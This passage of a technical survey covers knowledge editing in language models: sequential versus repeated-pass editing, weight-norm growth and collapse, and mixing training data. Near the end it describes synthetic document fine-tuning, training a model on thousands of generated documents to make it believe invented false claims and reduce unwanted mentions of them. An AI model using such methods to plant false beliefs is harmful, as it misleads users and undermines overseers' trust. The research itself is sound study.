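If the old answer survives, a later update can bring it back by accident. Nguyen and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on facts from CounterFact, then on facts from MQuAKE, and counted how often the model returned to the answers that the first round had replaced. With ordinary LoRA training, this happened in 11.5% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 17.1% for Qwen-3-4B. Some of these answers may never have gone away, because Qwen-3-4B still gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of reworded CounterFact questions right after the first round.

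Nguyen and colleagues give an example from football, in which one update changed the defender Gary Cahill's club from Chelsea to Crystal Palace. After a batch of updates about other players, the model with the LoRA adapter again answered Chelsea, and the model edited with MEMIT answered Arsenal. The later updates also changed players' clubs, so they probably interfered more than updates about chemistry would have, although Nguyen and colleagues call them unrelated.

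Nguyen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of the new answers in Qwen-3-4B but left the probability of the old ones high. A later update then only has to reduce the gap between them enough for the old answer to return, as in the earlier example with Lyon and Paris.

CoRSA, which trains for a large margin and low curvature, reduces the risk that the old answer comes back. With CoRSA, this happened in 3.7% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.7% for Qwen-3-4B. The method takes 1.8 to 2.5 times as much training time and requires knowing the old answer.

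Returning to old answers accounts for only part of the forgetting. In the same test, ordinary LoRA training on Llama-3.1-8B had a forgetting rate of 35.7%, so in many of these cases the model must have given an answer that was neither the updated one nor the original.

### Growing weights and sudden collapse

Closed-form editors can also fail abruptly in a long sequence. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME and MEMIT to write CounterFact facts one at a time into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The models forgot earlier edits slowly at first, then suddenly lost most of them, and further edits stopped working. With ROME, the sudden loss came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the facts, and the model could no longer do any ordinary language task. MEMIT lasted about 1,400 edits on GPT-J.

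The distance between the edited weights and the original ones also rose slowly and then jumped. With ROME, a single fact could cause the jump, and editing that fact into a fresh copy of the model disabled the copy too. With MEMIT, the fact edited at the jump did not disable a fresh copy, so the earlier edits must have contributed to the collapse.

Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned one layer with a tight limit on how far its weights could move. The model never collapsed suddenly, and almost every edit worked right after it was made. But the model soon forgot each edit, and at any time it retained only a handful of earlier ones. Testing each fact only right after its own update would have missed this forgetting.

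Later research links the collapse to the *norm* of the edited matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derive how an edit changes it. In the simplest version of a closed-form edit (with $C$ equal to the identity matrix), the editor replaces the value for one key $k$ and leaves the outputs for all inputs at right angles to $k$ alone. The squared norm therefore changes by the difference between the squared lengths of the new value and the old one, divided by the squared length of the key:

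$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. Liu and colleagues found that both values get longer as the norm increases, and that the new value lengthens faster. The norm therefore grows by a roughly constant percentage with each edit, which is exponential growth. If each edit added 0.5% to the squared norm, the norm would be 2.7 times its original size after 400 edits and 12 times after 1,000. This growth is easy to miss for the first hundred edits, which may be why the collapse seems so sudden.

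A large norm does harm because a transformer adds up the outputs of its layers, and a layer with very large outputs outweighs the rest. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. MEMIT increased the norms of the five edited layers to more than ten times their original size. These layers then produced 85% of the total length of the vectors the model adds up, and layer 8's share alone rose from 1% to almost 40%. AlphaEdit only doubled the norms, and layer 8's share reached 7%.

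They also blame overconfidence. The unedited Llama-3-8B gave the facts it knew an average probability of 0.49, while edited facts had probabilities of 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the editor. Their own editor, ENCORE, modifies MEMIT to stop strengthening a new object once it is more probable than any other word, and to penalize large weight changes. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with ENCORE, the new object was more probable than the old one for 88.8% of the facts, compared with 49.7% with MEMIT, which is about chance. The model edited with ENCORE also kept benchmark scores close to those of the unedited model.

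The penalty was the more effective of the two restraints, raising MEMIT's score to 85.7% by itself, compared with 65.8% for early stopping. Early stopping might still be useful for fine-tuning, which has the same problem with overconfidence.

A growing norm isn't necessarily harmful. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) report that the norm also rises during full fine-tuning, LoRA training and further pretraining, without apparent damage. They suggest that these methods avoid damage because all the matrices grow together, whereas an editor enlarges only a few. Uneven growth might be a concern for FT-M, which trains a single layer. It is a less likely explanation for the forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues observed, since their adapters changed all the attention and MLP matrices.

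Liu and colleagues stop the growth by rescaling every new value to the length typical of the unedited model. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT collapsed after 400 edits without the rescaling and after 1,500 with it. AlphaEdit collapsed after 4,000 edits without the rescaling, but with it had not collapsed after more than 20,000. In isolated edits of 1,000 facts, the rescaling changed reliability by at most one point, so testing single edits could not have shown that it lets AlphaEdit last at least five times as long.

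Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 19,086 ZsRE facts, one after another, lowered its reliability score from 36.1% to 8.6%.

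## Why repeated passes over all facts can reverse the result

A sequential editor never returns to a fact after training on it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, the editor FT-M did best with one fact per batch. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* later tested FT-M with several passes over the whole set of facts, and the models learned almost all of them.

### Two orders for the same training steps

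Suppose an editor takes 25 steps on each of three facts, for 75 steps in total. Depth-first training takes all 25 steps on the Lyon fact, then 25 on the baseball fact, then 25 on the Space Needle fact. Breadth-first training makes 25 passes over the three facts, taking one step on each per pass and shuffling the order before every pass. After the last step on the Lyon fact, depth-first training takes 50 more steps on other facts, while breadth-first training takes at most two.

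Yang and colleagues compared depth-first and breadth-first training on 1,000 ZsRE facts, with one fact per step in both and the other settings unchanged. The table shows results for two editors, FT-M and AdaLoRA. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that gives more of its trainable weights to the matrices that seem to need them. Each cell gives the depth-first score, then the breadth-first score, in percent.

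| Model | Editor | Reliability | Generalization | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B | FT-M | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FT-M | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 25.4 → 34.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AdaLoRA | 3.8 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 69.7 | 44.8 → 49.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AdaLoRA | 2.5 → 88.5 | 2.4 → 74.7 | 25.4 → 41.3 |
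| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AdaLoRA | 3.4 → 90.6 | 2.5 → 54.0 | 53.5 → 51.2 |

These are strict scores for answers the models generated freely. On CounterFact, FT-M's reliability also rose from between 60% and 80% to 99.9% on all three models.

Two other editors hardly gained from repeated passes, which don't help if an editor can't get the model to learn a fact in the first place. FT-L stayed at or near zero, and RoseLoRA, which Yang and colleagues think trains too few weights, never got above 4.1%.

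The depth-first score for Llama differs from the result in the earlier paper, where 1,000 sequential ZsRE edits with FT-M left Llama-3-8B at 1.3%. The later experiments used the instruction-tuned version of the model and trained it to stop after its answer. The earlier model had scored 87.9% under teacher forcing, so training the model to stop probably accounts for much of the rise from 1.3% to 75.3%, and the change of order for the rest. On Mistral-7B, the two papers report similar scores for sequential editing (46.5% and 41.1%), so the new order accounts for most of the improvement there.

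### Which facts depth-first training loses

Yang and colleagues also split the 1,000 facts at random into five groups of 200 and tracked each group's score during training with FT-M. After depth-first training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answered 51% of the first group's questions, 71% of the second's, 76% of the third's, 86% of the fourth's and 96% of the last group's. With breadth-first training, all five groups improved together and scored 97% to 99% after five epochs.

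The earlier paper did not settle whether a fact trained with FT-M is harmed more by the edits before it or by those after it. The last group reached 96% on a model that had already been through 800 edits, and the earlier groups had also scored high when first tested. So earlier edits did little to stop the model from learning new facts, and nearly all the loss came from later edits overwriting earlier ones. Too few training steps can't explain the loss, since the model had learned these facts before it lost them.

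### Why going back works

The two-key memory shows how repeated passes undo the overwriting. Writing fact 1 and then fact 2 left fact 1 at −0.44 instead of +1, an error of 1.44. The editor now starts a second pass by writing fact 1 again.

Because the keys have a cosine of 0.8, correcting an error of size $e$ in fact 1 shifts fact 2 by $0.8e$. Correcting fact 2 then shifts fact 1 back by $0.8 \times 0.8e = 0.64e$. Each round therefore multiplies the error in fact 1 by 0.64 and leaves fact 2 exactly right.

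| Round | Output for fact 1 (wanted: +1) | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.44 | 1.44 |
| 2 | +0.08 | 0.92 |
| 3 | +0.41 | 0.59 |
| 5 | +0.76 | 0.24 |
| 10 | +0.97 | 0.03 |

The weights approach the joint solution, $(1, -3)$. Sequential editing stops after the first row. More steps on fact 2 would not help, because its error is already zero.

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) proves general results for linear models of this kind. The results assume that some set of weights fits all the tasks, and that the model fits each task completely before moving to the next. When two tasks alternate, the distance to the joint solution is multiplied each round by the squared cosine of the angle between the tasks, which gives the 0.64 in the example. With more tasks, the model can forget almost everything by the end of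 a single pass, even though a joint solution exists. If the tasks keep repeating, forgetting must shrink towards zero. The paper's guarantee is better when the tasks repeat in random order than in a fixed cycle, which gives some support for shuffling the facts before each epoch.

But convergence can be slow. If two keys have a cosine of 0.99, each round removes only 2% of the error, so halving the error takes about 35 rounds. Repeated passes therefore help least with facts whose keys are nearly identical, as the keys for the two Vladimirs were in GPT-J's first layer.

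In this theory, the model trains on each task to completion on every pass. Depth-first training would therefore also converge if the editor made repeated passes over the facts. Yang and colleagues' comparison changed both whether the editor returns to a fact and how long it trains on that fact each time. The result for the linear model suggests that returning matters more. In a real network, training only briefly on each fact at a time may also help, because fitting one fact completely moves the weights further from values that fit the other facts.

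Breadth-first training lowered general capability in only one of the six comparisons with FT-M on ZsRE and CounterFact (Mistral-7B on ZsRE), even though the joint solution needs a longer weight change, which disturbs unrelated facts more. But capability was already very low without breadth-first training. The unedited models scored 57.3% (Llama), 44.8% (Mistral) and 58.5% (Qwen), and even the best FT-M result in the table, 39.3%, is 18 points below unedited Llama.

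### Larger batches within repeated passes

To reduce this damage, Yang and colleagues kept the repeated passes but put more facts into each step. FT-M's general capability rose substantially and overtook AdaLoRA's. AdaLoRA gained less, probably because its low-rank updates had already limited the damage. Larger batches reduced generalization slightly for FT-M and more noticeably for AdaLoRA. Each fact came with only one question and answer, and Yang and colleagues expect more varied training text to compensate for this loss.

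Larger batches may protect the model partly because they take fewer steps and so move the weights less. Training on 1,000 facts for 25 epochs takes 25,000 steps with a batch size of 1 and 250 with a batch size of 100.

These results differ from the single-pass experiment, in which larger batches made FT-M much worse, because joint training goes over all the facts repeatedly. Larger batches mean fewer steps in both regimes, but in joint training the next epoch can restore facts that the last one overwrote, while single-pass editing never trains on the overwritten groups again.

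The two regimes would be the same if a single group held all the facts, because training on that group until the model gives every answer is joint training with the largest possible batch. The experiment used groups of at most 80 facts, so it couldn't reach the group size at which the score might have recovered.

The results in *KLOD* make it unlikely that dilution alone caused the single-pass decline. Its editor trained on 3,000 facts in batches of 100 for 25 epochs, or 750 steps. Each fact was used in 25 steps and contributed a hundredth of the gradient in each. A single pass over 30 groups of 100, with 25 steps per group, would have the same number of steps and the same dilution. *KLOD*'s editor still achieved reliability above 99% on both models and both test sets, although this was measured under teacher forcing.

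Editing facts in groups in a single pass also does badly with other editors. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier editors degraded Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B more when they wrote ten facts per step than when they wrote one. The ten-fact runs had 500 steps, or 5,000 facts in total. If the single-fact runs also had 500 steps, they wrote only 500 facts, which could explain the smaller degradation even if grouping does no harm.

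### LocFT-BF

Yang and colleagues developed an editor called LocFT-BF ("localized fine-tuning" with a breadth-first order), which combines repeated passes, larger batches and a new choice of which weights to train. Earlier fine-tuning editors had mostly trained the same layers that closed-form editors change, with little evidence that those layers suit fine-tuning.

To find better parts of the model to train, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one part of one layer at a time on 1,000 ZsRE facts. They tried the whole layer, its attention matrices, its MLP, and two of the MLP's matrices separately, which makes 160 options for Llama-3-8B. Nearly all gave almost perfect reliability. Generalization was best in early layers, around the third to the eighth, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. General capability held up better in later layers, and when they trained only one MLP matrix.

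Yang and colleagues therefore had to choose mainly between generalization and general capability, and they prioritized capability. They chose the MLP's output matrix in layer 22 of Llama-3-8B and layer 6 of Qwen2.5-7B, and all of layer 23 in Mistral-7B. Many locations work, which is also evidence against the idea that a fact has to go into one particular place.

They then taught each model 3,000 facts from ZsRE, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, a set of real facts from Wikipedia. Reliability was between 98.9% and 99.7% in all nine combinations of model and dataset, on average 34 points above the next best editor. General capability stayed within 0.4 points of the unedited model's for Llama, did not fall for Qwen, and fell by 2 to 3 points for Mistral. Since they had picked the layers using ZsRE facts, the results on other data are more informative. Reliability was about 98% on 930 medical facts.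 It was 96.3% on 1,000 QAEdit facts in a different kind of Qwen model, but that model answered only 40.7% of the reworded QAEdit questions correctly.

Generalization also varied with the training software. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 3,000-fact tests in another library, Llama's generalization on CounterFact rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. That library averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch instead of first averaging within each example. They attribute such differences to low-level software choices, so a gap of a few points in generalization between two papers means little.

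With the same library, they also trained all of the model's weights. On ZsRE, this raised Llama's generalization from 79.1% to 87.6% but cut its general capability to 40.4% and Mistral's to 16.1%. They conclude that full fine-tuning is too destructive for editing. But Qwen's capability after full fine-tuning on ZsRE was 59.1%, slightly above the unedited model's.

LocFT-BF also works at a much larger scale. With 100,000 ZsRE facts, it kept near-perfect reliability on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and preserved their general capability. On Qwen2.5-72B, reliability was 99.8% and general capability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

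Generalization was worse, and it declined as the number of facts grew. On the 72-billion-parameter model, it was 57.6% with 100,000 facts. It was also lower in larger models. With 1,000 facts, it was 83% for the 7-billion version of Qwen2.5, 78% to 79% for the 14-billion version, and between 65% and 70% for the two larger ones. A larger model may fit the exact training question more easily without changing its answers to other wordings. The choice of layers could also be a cause, because Yang and colleagues searched for the best layer only in the smallest model and used that result to choose the layers for the others.

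LocFT-BF has every fact available from the start and goes through the set repeatedly, although these tests are described as "lifelong" editing. *KLOD* rightly calls this procedure joint optimization and distinguishes it from online editing, where facts arrive one at a time. The 34-point lead is therefore partly due to having all the facts at once. To use LocFT-BF's training order, an editor has to keep the old facts and train on them again whenever new ones arrive.

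### What happens to neighbouring facts

Yang and colleagues measured general capability but not locality. In *KLOD*, a different research group ran LocFT-BF with its official code and measured both. LocFT-BF's reliability on 3,000 facts was again above 99%. FT-M, trained depth-first on the same facts, reached 48.8% on ZsRE and 0.7% on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This supports the main finding, though LocFT-BF also trained a different layer and used larger batches.

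After the CounterFact edits, however, only 1.9% of Llama's predictions on the locality questions matched those of the unedited model, and repeating the training with other random seeds gave almost the same result. For Qwen2.5-7B, 8.1% matched. On ZsRE, whose locality questions are less closely related to the edits, the figures were 51% for Llama and 69% for Qwen.

Llama's general capability also fell from 62.1% to 41.9% after the CounterFact edits, whereas Yang and colleagues found almost no loss. Both groups trained the same matrix and averaged scores on the same five benchmarks. They must have run the benchmarks differently, because their scores for the unedited model differ by five points, but this hardly explains a 20-point loss in one paper and almost none in the other. Both groups found capability unchanged after the ZsRE edits. The claim that LocFT-BF preserves general capability is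 therefore well supported for ZsRE but uncertain for CounterFact.

Much of the damage seems to come from the loss function. *KLOD* proposes an editor that also trains breadth-first but stops raising an answer's probability once it reaches 0.85. The editor penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of all other tokens and changes in what the model predicts while reading the question. On Llama and CounterFact, this raised locality from 1.9% to 44.8% and left reliability at 99.7%, while generalization fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. Stopping early did little by itself, since locality was 2.0% without the two penalties.

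Even with the penalties, fine-tuning changed more than half of the predictions on the CounterFact locality questions. With 150,000 ZsRE facts, reliability was around 90%, and locality was roughly 30% for LocFT-BF and 60% for the modified loss. Repeated passes let a model learn many edits, but they don't prevent those edits from changing its answers about other facts.

### How the results fit together

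The table compares the main results. "One pass" means that the editor may have taken several steps on a fact but never returned to it. The last column adds a short title for each of the two papers by Yang and colleagues.

| Training | Passes | Facts per batch | Tested on | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, isolated edits | Fresh copy per fact | 1 | Llama-3-8B, QAEdit | 56.0% reliability | Yang and colleagues, *Mirage* |
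| FT-M, sequential | One | 1 | Llama-3-8B, 1,000 QAEdit facts | 22.9% reliability | Yang and colleagues, *Mirage* |
| FT-M, single-pass groups | One | 1 to 80 | Llama-3-8B, QAEdit | Best with 1, below 30% for 1,000 facts | Yang and colleagues, *Mirage* |
| MEMIT, single-pass groups | One | 1 to 4,096 | Llama-3-8B, 4,096 CounterFact facts | Best with 1,024 | Yoon and colleagues |
| LoRA, sequential | One | 1 | Qwen3-4B, 20 invented facts | 1% or 46% on earlier facts, depending on the training text | O'Neill and colleagues |
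| FT-M, depth-first | One | 1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1,000 ZsRE facts | 75.3% reliability, 28.3% capability | Yang and colleagues, *Done Right* |
| FT-M, joint | Several | 1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1,000 ZsRE facts | 99.7% reliability, 39.3% capability | Yang and colleagues, *Done Right* |
| LocFT-BF, joint | Several | Many | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 3,000 ZsRE facts | 99.0% reliability, 57.0% capability | Yang and colleagues, *Done Right* |
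| LocFT-BF, joint | Several | 100 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 3,000 CounterFact facts | 99.8% reliability, 1.9% locality | *KLOD* |

A batch size of 1 can therefore be best for FT-M in a single pass, even though joint training is the best way to get many facts into one model. Most rows differ in several ways, including the test set and whether the model learned to stop after its answer. The cleanest comparison is between depth-first and joint training with FT-M, where only the order of the steps changed by design.

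In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Yang and colleagues sum up their case as "Wrong pipeline, wrong conclusion." This is a fair criticism of studies that dismissed fine-tuning after testing it sequentially. But it doesn't settle whether a fact is learned better alone, because depth-first training doesn't test edits in isolation.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares isolated edits with joint training on the same facts, using the same editor and the same number of steps per fact. For Llama on ZsRE, the published scores are 70.6% for isolated edits with FT-M and 99.7% for joint training. This gap is not good evidence that a model learns a fact better alongside others, because the isolated edits came from the earlier paper, whose models had no training in when to stop. With a stop signal, isolated edits would probably also score close to 100%, since the last group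 in depth-first training still reached 96%.

Reliability would then be too close to its ceiling to distinguish the two regimes, so the test would have to rely on generalization and locality. These two measures could favor different regimes. Joint training gives the model practice in answering many different questions, which may help it handle rewordings. An isolated edit is less likely to disturb other answers, as Pletenev and colleagues found. Their experiment comes closest to the missing comparison, but they didn't also train the model on each fact in the large set separately.

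A fair comparison would train each of 1,000 fresh copies of a model on a different fact for 25 steps, and train one more copy on all 1,000 facts for 25 epochs with a batch size of 1. Each method would take 25,000 training steps in total, although testing 1,000 models would take longer than testing one.

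## How the other examples in the training set help or harm

LocFT-BF trained on edits alone, with a single question and answer for each fact. Many researchers add other material and call the result "mixed" data, whether they added rewordings of the edited facts, facts that should stay unchanged, or ordinary text such as web pages. Each of these changes the update in a different way, so whether mixing helps depends on what is added.

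### What each addition does to the update

In the two-key memory, the output for fact 1 must again rise by 1, but the second key can now belong to a rewording, an unchanged fact or another edit. The table gives the weight change that produces the right output for both keys in each case.

| Second example | Wanted change | Weight change for both | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording of fact 1 | +1 | (1, 0.33) | 1.05 |
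| Fact that should stay unchanged | 0 | (1, −1.33) | 1.67 |
| Edit that needs the opposite change | −1 | (1, −3) | 3.16 |

A rewording needs almost the same update as the edit itself, so including one barely lengthens the update. Protecting an unchanged fact takes a longer update, which raises the expected squared disturbance to a random third key to 2.8 times that of the unprotected edit. Protection therefore moves some of the damage to facts outside the training set. Protection makes no difference to a fact whose key is at right angles to the edit's, because the edit would not have affected that fact anyway.

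At first, including a fact that the model already knows only dilutes the edits. Once the edits begin to change the model's answer about that fact, training on it pulls the weights back. Ordinary text works the same way, but its loss covers every word, so it also helps preserve how the model writes whole sentences.

### Adding the ingredients one by one

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, trained GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits together and added the ingredients one at a time. They used CounterFact's original, lenient scoring. All figures are percentages.

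| Training | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Edits only, loss on the whole sentence | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| Edits only, loss on the answer | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| With paraphrases added | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| With paraphrases and unedited facts added | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |

Leaving the prompt out of the loss mainly helped the model learn the edits. Adding the paraphrases then raised generalization by 30 points, and adding the unedited facts restored about three quarters of the locality that the model had lost. With everything added, fine-tuning was about level with MEMIT, which scored 98.9% on the edits, 88.6% on generalization and 73.7% on locality. When Gangadhar and Stratos trained only layers 3 to 5, the additions had similar effects and locality reached 80.2%.

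Much of the gain from the paraphrases on CounterFact may only reflect the model learning to ignore irrelevant text. Gangadhar and Stratos made 15 paraphrases per edit by putting random text in front of the original prompt, and CounterFact's test questions also tend to begin with irrelevant text. On ZsRE, which tests real rewordings, the paraphrases raised generalization from 91.7% to 98.7%.

The unedited facts were 20 random statements per edit from the data set's training portion. More training can't explain why they improved locality, since further training on the edits alone would be expected to lower it. But they may not work only by reminding the model of what it knows, because one of the two examples printed in the paper places Haines Borough in Nevada, when it is in Alaska. If many of the statements were false, some of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps the wider range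 of answers, which makes it harder for the model to reduce its loss by favouring the new objects everywhere.

Part of the rise in ZsRE's locality scores must have come from the model learning to answer more of the data set's questions correctly. The fully augmented model scored 35.6%, compared with 27.0% for the unedited one. Protecting the answers it already had could at most have kept the score at 27.0%.

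Training on unedited facts did not keep the model's writing fluent. Gangadhar and Stratos measured fluency by the variety of word sequences in generated text. The original GPT-J scored 622, the model trained with answer-only loss 564, and the model trained with paraphrases and unedited facts only 352. All of these examples trained the model on short answers, never on longer passages. Adding a loss on Wikipedia text, with a weight of 10%, brought fluency back to 609 and lowered the overall editing score only from 86.5 to 84.8.

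### Similar facts for one edit, random facts for many

Gangadhar and Stratos also made isolated edits, this time to GPT-2 XL. For each edit, they added the 15 facts with the most similar sentence embeddings. They report that this helped more than adding random facts, but they give no scores for random facts in this setting. They suspect fine-tuning is more sensitive to the choice of examples when there are few of them.

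A more specific reason may be the overlap between keys. A handful of random facts will rarely include one whose key is close to the edit's, so they do little to constrain the update. The joint run had 200,000 random facts, so many edits would have had at least one with a close key by chance.

The main results for isolated training come from GPT-2 XL and those for joint training from the larger GPT-J, so they can't be compared directly. However, Gangadhar and Stratos repeated the joint CounterFact run on GPT-2 XL to study the effect of LoRA, and that run allows a nearly direct comparison.

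| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 isolated edits, similar facts added | 98.6 | 87.3 | 69.0 |
| 10,000 edits together, random facts added | 98.8 | 86.5 | 74.3 |

Training on 10,000 facts together lowered almost none of the model's scores on the three measures by more than a little, and locality was 5 points higher. The original model's scores on the two samples differ by less than one point, so the joint run did not have easier questions. The joint run used different protective facts and probably a different amount of training per edit, and the lenient scoring could hide a small loss. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that facts learned together must interfere badly.

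### Statements and questions

People often ask about a fact in a form that differs from the text the model learned it from. In *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), models correctly answered 86.6% of unseen questions after training on statements and questions together, but 9.7% after training on statements first and questions second. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) quotes the first figure as 88.6%. This is probably a copying error, as the next paper in the original series, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), gives the figure as "over 85%".

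Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details in a fixed order, beginning with the date of birth. The models also trained on questions about half of the people and were tested on questions about the other half. In the run that mixed biographies and questions, 80% of the entries were questions, far more than in ordinary training data.

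Two-stage training failed even though the models could recite the biographies almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for each detail in the models' internal activations. When the training set had one biography per person, they could read a person's employer from the activations only just before the text named it. The model had linked the employer to everything earlier in the biography, including the birthday and university, rather than to the name alone, so a question that gave only the name did not retrieve the employer.

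Varying the text solved this problem without mixed training. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, two-stage training reached 96.6% accuracy, higher than mixed training on single biographies. Accuracy was 41% when only the wording varied, and 70% with five biographies that differed only in sentence order. Varying some people's biographies also improved the model's answers about people whose biographies were not varied.

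The results from Zhang and colleagues are more relevant to fine-tuning an existing model than the original figures. They trained models on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 74.7% of the unseen questions after mixed training and 35.9% after two-stage training, and Pythia-2.8B answered 48.9% and 10.5%. The two regimes used similar numbers of examples with Llama. Both models still reproduced about 97% of the biographical details, so forgetting can't explain the gap. Consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation, Llama gave 78.9% of birth dates correctly after two-stage training but only 16.4% of employers, which came later in the biography.

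Zhang and colleagues also found that statements and questions about the same fact had similar gradients throughout mixed training, but not in two-stage training. They measured these gradients with respect to the model's internal activations, not its weights. They chose which activation directions to compare partly by how well those directions separated successful from failed answers, so a clear separation is less surprising. This supports the idea that mixing makes statements and questions share an update, but it is weaker evidence than the difference in accuracy.

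### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two kinds of learning. They first trained two copies of Pythia-410M on 1,000 invented countries and their capitals. They trained one copy only on statements, such as "The capital of A is B," and the other on the same facts in five forms, including questions, dialogues and commands. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

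Both copies completed the new statements correctly more than 99% of the time. Neither had seen list entries like "- Capital of X:" during training. When given one as a prompt, the copy trained on statements gave the right capital 0% of the time, and the copy trained on five forms did so 97.7% of the time. Training the statements copy four times as long on the new facts left its score at 0%.

The fact was still in the weights. Jang and colleagues took the activation that the statement prompt produces just before the answer and inserted it while the model processed the list entry. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. An activation from a statement about a different country worked almost as well, so the inserted activation carried information about how to retrieve a capital rather than the capital itself.

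Examples about other facts can therefore help a model use a new one. The earlier facts didn't have to be true. Training on wrong capitals raised accuracy on list entries to 63.9%, and training on currencies raised it to 90.0%. Adding other forms during the training on new facts also helped. When 5% of the new facts appeared in the five forms, the model correctly answered 38.1% of the list entries for facts it had seen only as statements, and when 20% did, it answered 74.4%. When 5% of the facts appeared as reworded statements instead, accuracy was 0.3%, so rewordings don't necessarily prepare a model for every kind of request.

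The questions came before the facts in this experiment, but after them in Allen-Zhu and Li's two-stage experiment. Separate stages can evidently work if the model has learned how to answer questions before it is trained on the new facts. Most models that people edit have already been trained to answer questions, so they should depend less on added questions. Even without the extra forms, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list entries.

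A model may therefore score low on generalization without any interference, because it learned the fact well but cannot retrieve it from the test's wording. Fine-tuning on a single sentence gives the model no practice with other forms, while a joint training set can provide that practice even if only a small share of its facts appear in several forms.

### Thousands of documents about one fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning uses much more varied training text. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat one invented claim as true, and a second model trains on them. In the main experiments in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained on 40,000 such documents for a single claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at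 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Writing the documents cost $16 to $80 per claim, depending on the model used.

Models usually began to accept a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues then kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. More variety helped a great deal when the claim mattered only indirectly, such as when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, but made little difference when they asked about the claim directly. Varied examples had a similar advantage in sequential writing.

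When trained on so many documents about one subject without ordinary text mixed in, the models brought up the claim in answers where it didn't belong. In one illustration, a model that had learned a false claim about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentions the drug when someone asks about careers in health policy. Even a single edit can therefore interfere with a model's answers on other subjects.

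Mixing in an equal amount of web text made the model less likely to mention the documents' subject in unrelated contexts. Slocum and colleagues reduced these mentions further by starting each document with a fixed marker and leaving the marker out of the loss. The model could then learn to mention the subject only after the marker. Using 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also helped, but weakened the model's belief in the claim.

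*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) examines another approach: training one version of a model on documents, then transferring the resulting weight change to another version. Earlier researchers used such transfers because training a finished chat model on narrow data can damage it.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether claims interfere with one another, because Slocum and colleagues normally implanted one claim per model. They put 20 false and 20 true claims into a single Llama-3.1-8B, but only to see whether its activations distinguished the false claims from the true ones. They didn't compare the result with 40 models that had learned one claim each.

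### When the facts are too small a share

Too much ordinary text can also keep a model from learning new facts. Experiments in 2025 trained models from scratch on invented biographies mixed with web text. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the mix, the models memorized almost none of them, even with long training, but just above that threshold they memorized many. The threshold was lower for larger models.

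A simple calculation shows why there can be a threshold at all. Suppose storing a fact takes $b$ bits of a model's capacity and saves about $b$ bits of loss each time the fact appears. If the fact appears $f$ times per token of training text, each bit spent on it lowers the average loss by $f$. Let $m$ be the reduction from spending one more bit on ordinary text instead. A model that makes the best use of its capacity stores the fact only if

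$$f > m$$

If all the facts are equally frequent, they pass the threshold together as their share of the mixture rises. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in ordinary text, so $m$ is smaller and rarer facts become worth storing. Training longer on the same mixture doesn't change either side of the inequality.

This kind of threshold is less likely when an editor fine-tunes a model on a few thousand facts, because even a small adapter has far more capacity than those facts need. Dilution can have a similar effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned only 48% of its new facts in ten epochs when ten known facts were added for each new one. More epochs should help the model learn the rest if the cause is dilution, but not if the facts fall below a capacity threshold.

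### Which mixtures reduce interference

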